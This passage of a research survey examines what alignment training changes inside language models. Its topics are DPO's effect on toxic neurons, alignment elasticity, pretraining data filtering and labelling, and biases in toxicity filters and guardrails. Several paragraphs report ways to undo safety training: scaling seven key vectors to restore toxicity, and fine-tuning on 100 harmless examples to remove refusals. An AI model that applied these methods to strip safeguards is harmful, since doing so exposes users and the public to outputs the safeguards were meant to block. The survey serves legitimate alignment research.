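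Post-training may also do more than adjust traits that pretraining formed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares aligned models from five families with their base versions on seven biases that a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, can trigger. The base models had weak directions for these biases, and alignment tuning made them three to five times stronger and more effective at changing behaviour. For sycophancy at least, the direction a developer finds in a finished model may get much of its strength from post-training.

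### What preference training leaves in place

The idea that alignment training bypasses toxicity without removing it comes largely from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT2-medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Part of each layer in such a model consists of thousands of neurons, and their combined output is

$$\sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

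Here $x$ is the incoming activation, and the key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ becomes active. The neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the model's main channel. The function $\phi$ is close to zero for most negative inputs. The researchers used a linear probe for toxicity to find value vectors that make insults and obscenities more likely.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Average toxicity on the hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the parameters hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted $x$ so that it activated these neurons less. When they multiplied just seven of the key vectors by ten, toxicity rose again to 0.458 with almost no change in perplexity.

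A few toxic neurons account for much less of DPO's effect in larger models. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested GPT2-medium and three newer models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to the activations they had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium but only 3% in Llama. Most of the effect came from small changes in the activations of neurons throughout the network, some of which weakened toxicity while others strengthened its opposite. DPO again left the weights almost unchanged, so the larger models probably retain the toxic capability too. However, removing the safeguard from them may take more than changing seven vectors.

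Yang and colleagues also used their findings to steer the models without retraining. The table shows the results for Llama. Lower toxicity and loss are better, as are higher scores in the last column, which measures how closely the model's continuations match real Wikipedia text.

| Method | Toxicity | Loss | Overlap with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| Subtracting the probe direction | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 |
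| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| Editing many neurons | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |

Editing many neurons halved toxicity with almost no increase in loss, in a model whose developer had not added toxic text to make it steerable. Li and colleagues tested only one steering method, and a better one might narrow the gap between their clean and toxic-data models. The scores can't be compared between the studies because they used different models and toxicity classifiers.

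*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) challenges the idea that alignment training only bypasses harmful behaviour. The researchers removed weights that support harmful answers from several released models. Fully aligned versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo then gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers also disabled refusal. A Mistral model without explicit safety training either still gave harmful answers or lost much of its general ability. Alignment training therefore seems to make harmful behaviour easier to separate from useful behaviour. If post-training can do this, developers have less reason to add harmful text in pretraining for the same purpose.

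### Do models return to their pretraining behaviour?

Further training might undo alignment by pulling a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets acting as stiffer springs. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to dataset $i$ changes by $\Delta_i$, and their theory predicts that

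$$|D_i|\,\Delta_i$$

is about the same for every dataset, where $|D_i|$ is the dataset's size. A model with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion tokens of alignment data would therefore lose about 5,900 times as much of its fit to the alignment data.

This would be a reason to put large amounts of safety material into pretraining, but not to put it at any particular point. The theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, so its result is the same whether safety text came first or last.

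Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe replies or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. But training on unsafe replies would make a model less safe whatever it had learned in pretraining. Neutral data would better test whether pretraining itself makes a model revert to its earlier behaviour.

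*Alignment Pretraining* includes such a test, which found no elasticity. After further training on harmless questions and code, every model's rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its post-training level. Elasticity would have moved the model trained on misaligned stories throughout pretraining back towards its much higher rate before post-training.

Refusals can disappear much faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 aligned with DPO gave no harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful replies, it answered 67% of the harmful requests. In the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* experiments, chemistry training similarly weakened the models' refusals but not their values. Refusals may disappear faster because Alpaca teaches a model to do whatever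 the user asks, which conflicts directly with refusing, but teaches it little about how an AI should use power.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a pull towards pretraining. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives an aligned reply, let $a_i$ be the probability of each possible next token in its aligned replies, and let $b_i$ be the same for its other replies. In the simplest version of their theory, the model's own habits contribute a force on alignment of

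$$-p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2.$$

When the model is mostly aligned, the first term dominates and the force makes it less aligned. When it is mostly misaligned, the second term dominates and the force makes it more aligned. The force also depends on how repetitive the replies are. If every aligned reply continues with the same token, the first sum is 1, but with ten equally likely tokens it is 0.1. Varied safety examples should therefore last better than one stock refusal, and the researchers' experiments on the diversity of training data are consistent with this.

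Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost their alignment regained it faster than they first learned it. Earlier training therefore still affects a model after the behaviour it taught has gone. Safety material in pretraining might likewise help post-training, but these experiments only covered fine-tuning.

Developers may also be able to make the effects of post-training last longer. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for beneficial traits across many situations. Prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour had less effect on this model than on one trained with the same amount of compute but without this focus.

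### What developers say they do

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 explains why the company did not filter toxic text from the pretraining data. Meta left out some sites with a lot of personal information but did no further filtering for safety. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. It also argued that an unfiltered model would need fewer examples in safety tuning. Li and colleagues set out to test a similar claim two years later. Meta did not release a filtered Llama 2 for comparison, so its paper provides little evidence on whether the company was right.

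The AI company Reflection did more filtering for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, sensitive personal information and duplicate text from 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. It left filters for individual harms to future models. The report's account of safety in pretraining covers only filtering, not the labelling of harmful text.

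Beam's refusals come from post-training, which included harmful requests, attempted attacks and harmless requests that sound harmful. After this training, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. But anyone can download the model and try to train the refusals away. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that filters for hazardous knowledge are most useful for this kind of release. Reflection rates the added risk as limited, partly because comparable open models already exist.

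Quality filters can remove far more text than filters for harm. After removing near-duplicates, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text, and quality filters cut this to 6.7 trillion. Abusive posts are often short and badly written, so these filters probably remove many of them. A developer without a toxicity filter may therefore still train on a corpus much cleaner than the web.

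Quality filters also make mistakes with difficult subjects. Reflection tested classifiers on a small set of hard cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the corpus Li, Tang and colleagues used for their safety verdicts, scored 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91.

Labelling seems much rarer than filtering in commercial models. The clearest example of labelling is still Google's PaLM 2, which used control tokens for toxicity in 2023. OpenAI filtered hazardous text for gpt-oss. Anthropic has published experiments on filtering and on removable modules, but has not used the modules in its products. Most developers disclose too little about their data for outsiders to tell whether they filter, label or do both.

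### What filters remove and what they miss

Any developer who labels harmful text needs a classifier, and it will probably resemble those already used for filtering. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on web text: a list of slurs, the list of sexual terms used to filter C4, the toxicity classifier supplied with the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. They compared these filters with three guardrails, which are language models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs.

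The list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. The guardrails showed similar differences. However, these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are much higher than the rates on ordinary web text. This selection could also exaggerate or hide differences between groups.

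Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. In one case, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how to scrape a wart to examine it. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an error rate for typical filtered text. The students also decided whether to delete each sentence, not whether it was toxic. Someone might keep a sentence that quotes a slur, for example, and still agree with a "toxic" label.

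The effect of these errors on a labelled model would depend on how strict the classifier is. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless text about most people and 8% of harmless text about one minority. Text about the minority then becomes only 3% rarer, relative to other text, among documents labelled "clean". If a stricter threshold raises these rates to 40% and 64%, text about the minority becomes 40% rarer. Korbak and colleagues used a very strict threshold to keep their "good" class free of toxic text, so this could be a serious drawback of their method.

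In both cases, harmless text about the minority is 1.6 times as likely as other harmless text to be labelled "toxic". A steering direction based on the difference between the two labels could therefore represent text about the minority as well as abuse, even when the "clean" text is almost unaffected.

The filters also missed harmful text. Of the 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged, one guardrail classified 2,948 as toxic or otherwise harmful in how they represented people. Another often flagged sentences the filters had missed for privacy or intellectual property problems, and sometimes for content about weapons. The filters were not built to detect these problems. A toxicity classifier would therefore label polite instructions for making a weapon as "clean", and a model asked for clean text could still produce them.

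Using a language model to write the labels would not settle what counts as harmful. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between the guardrails on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Two developers who labelled the same corpus with different guardrails could therefore train models that learn quite different meanings of "unsafe".
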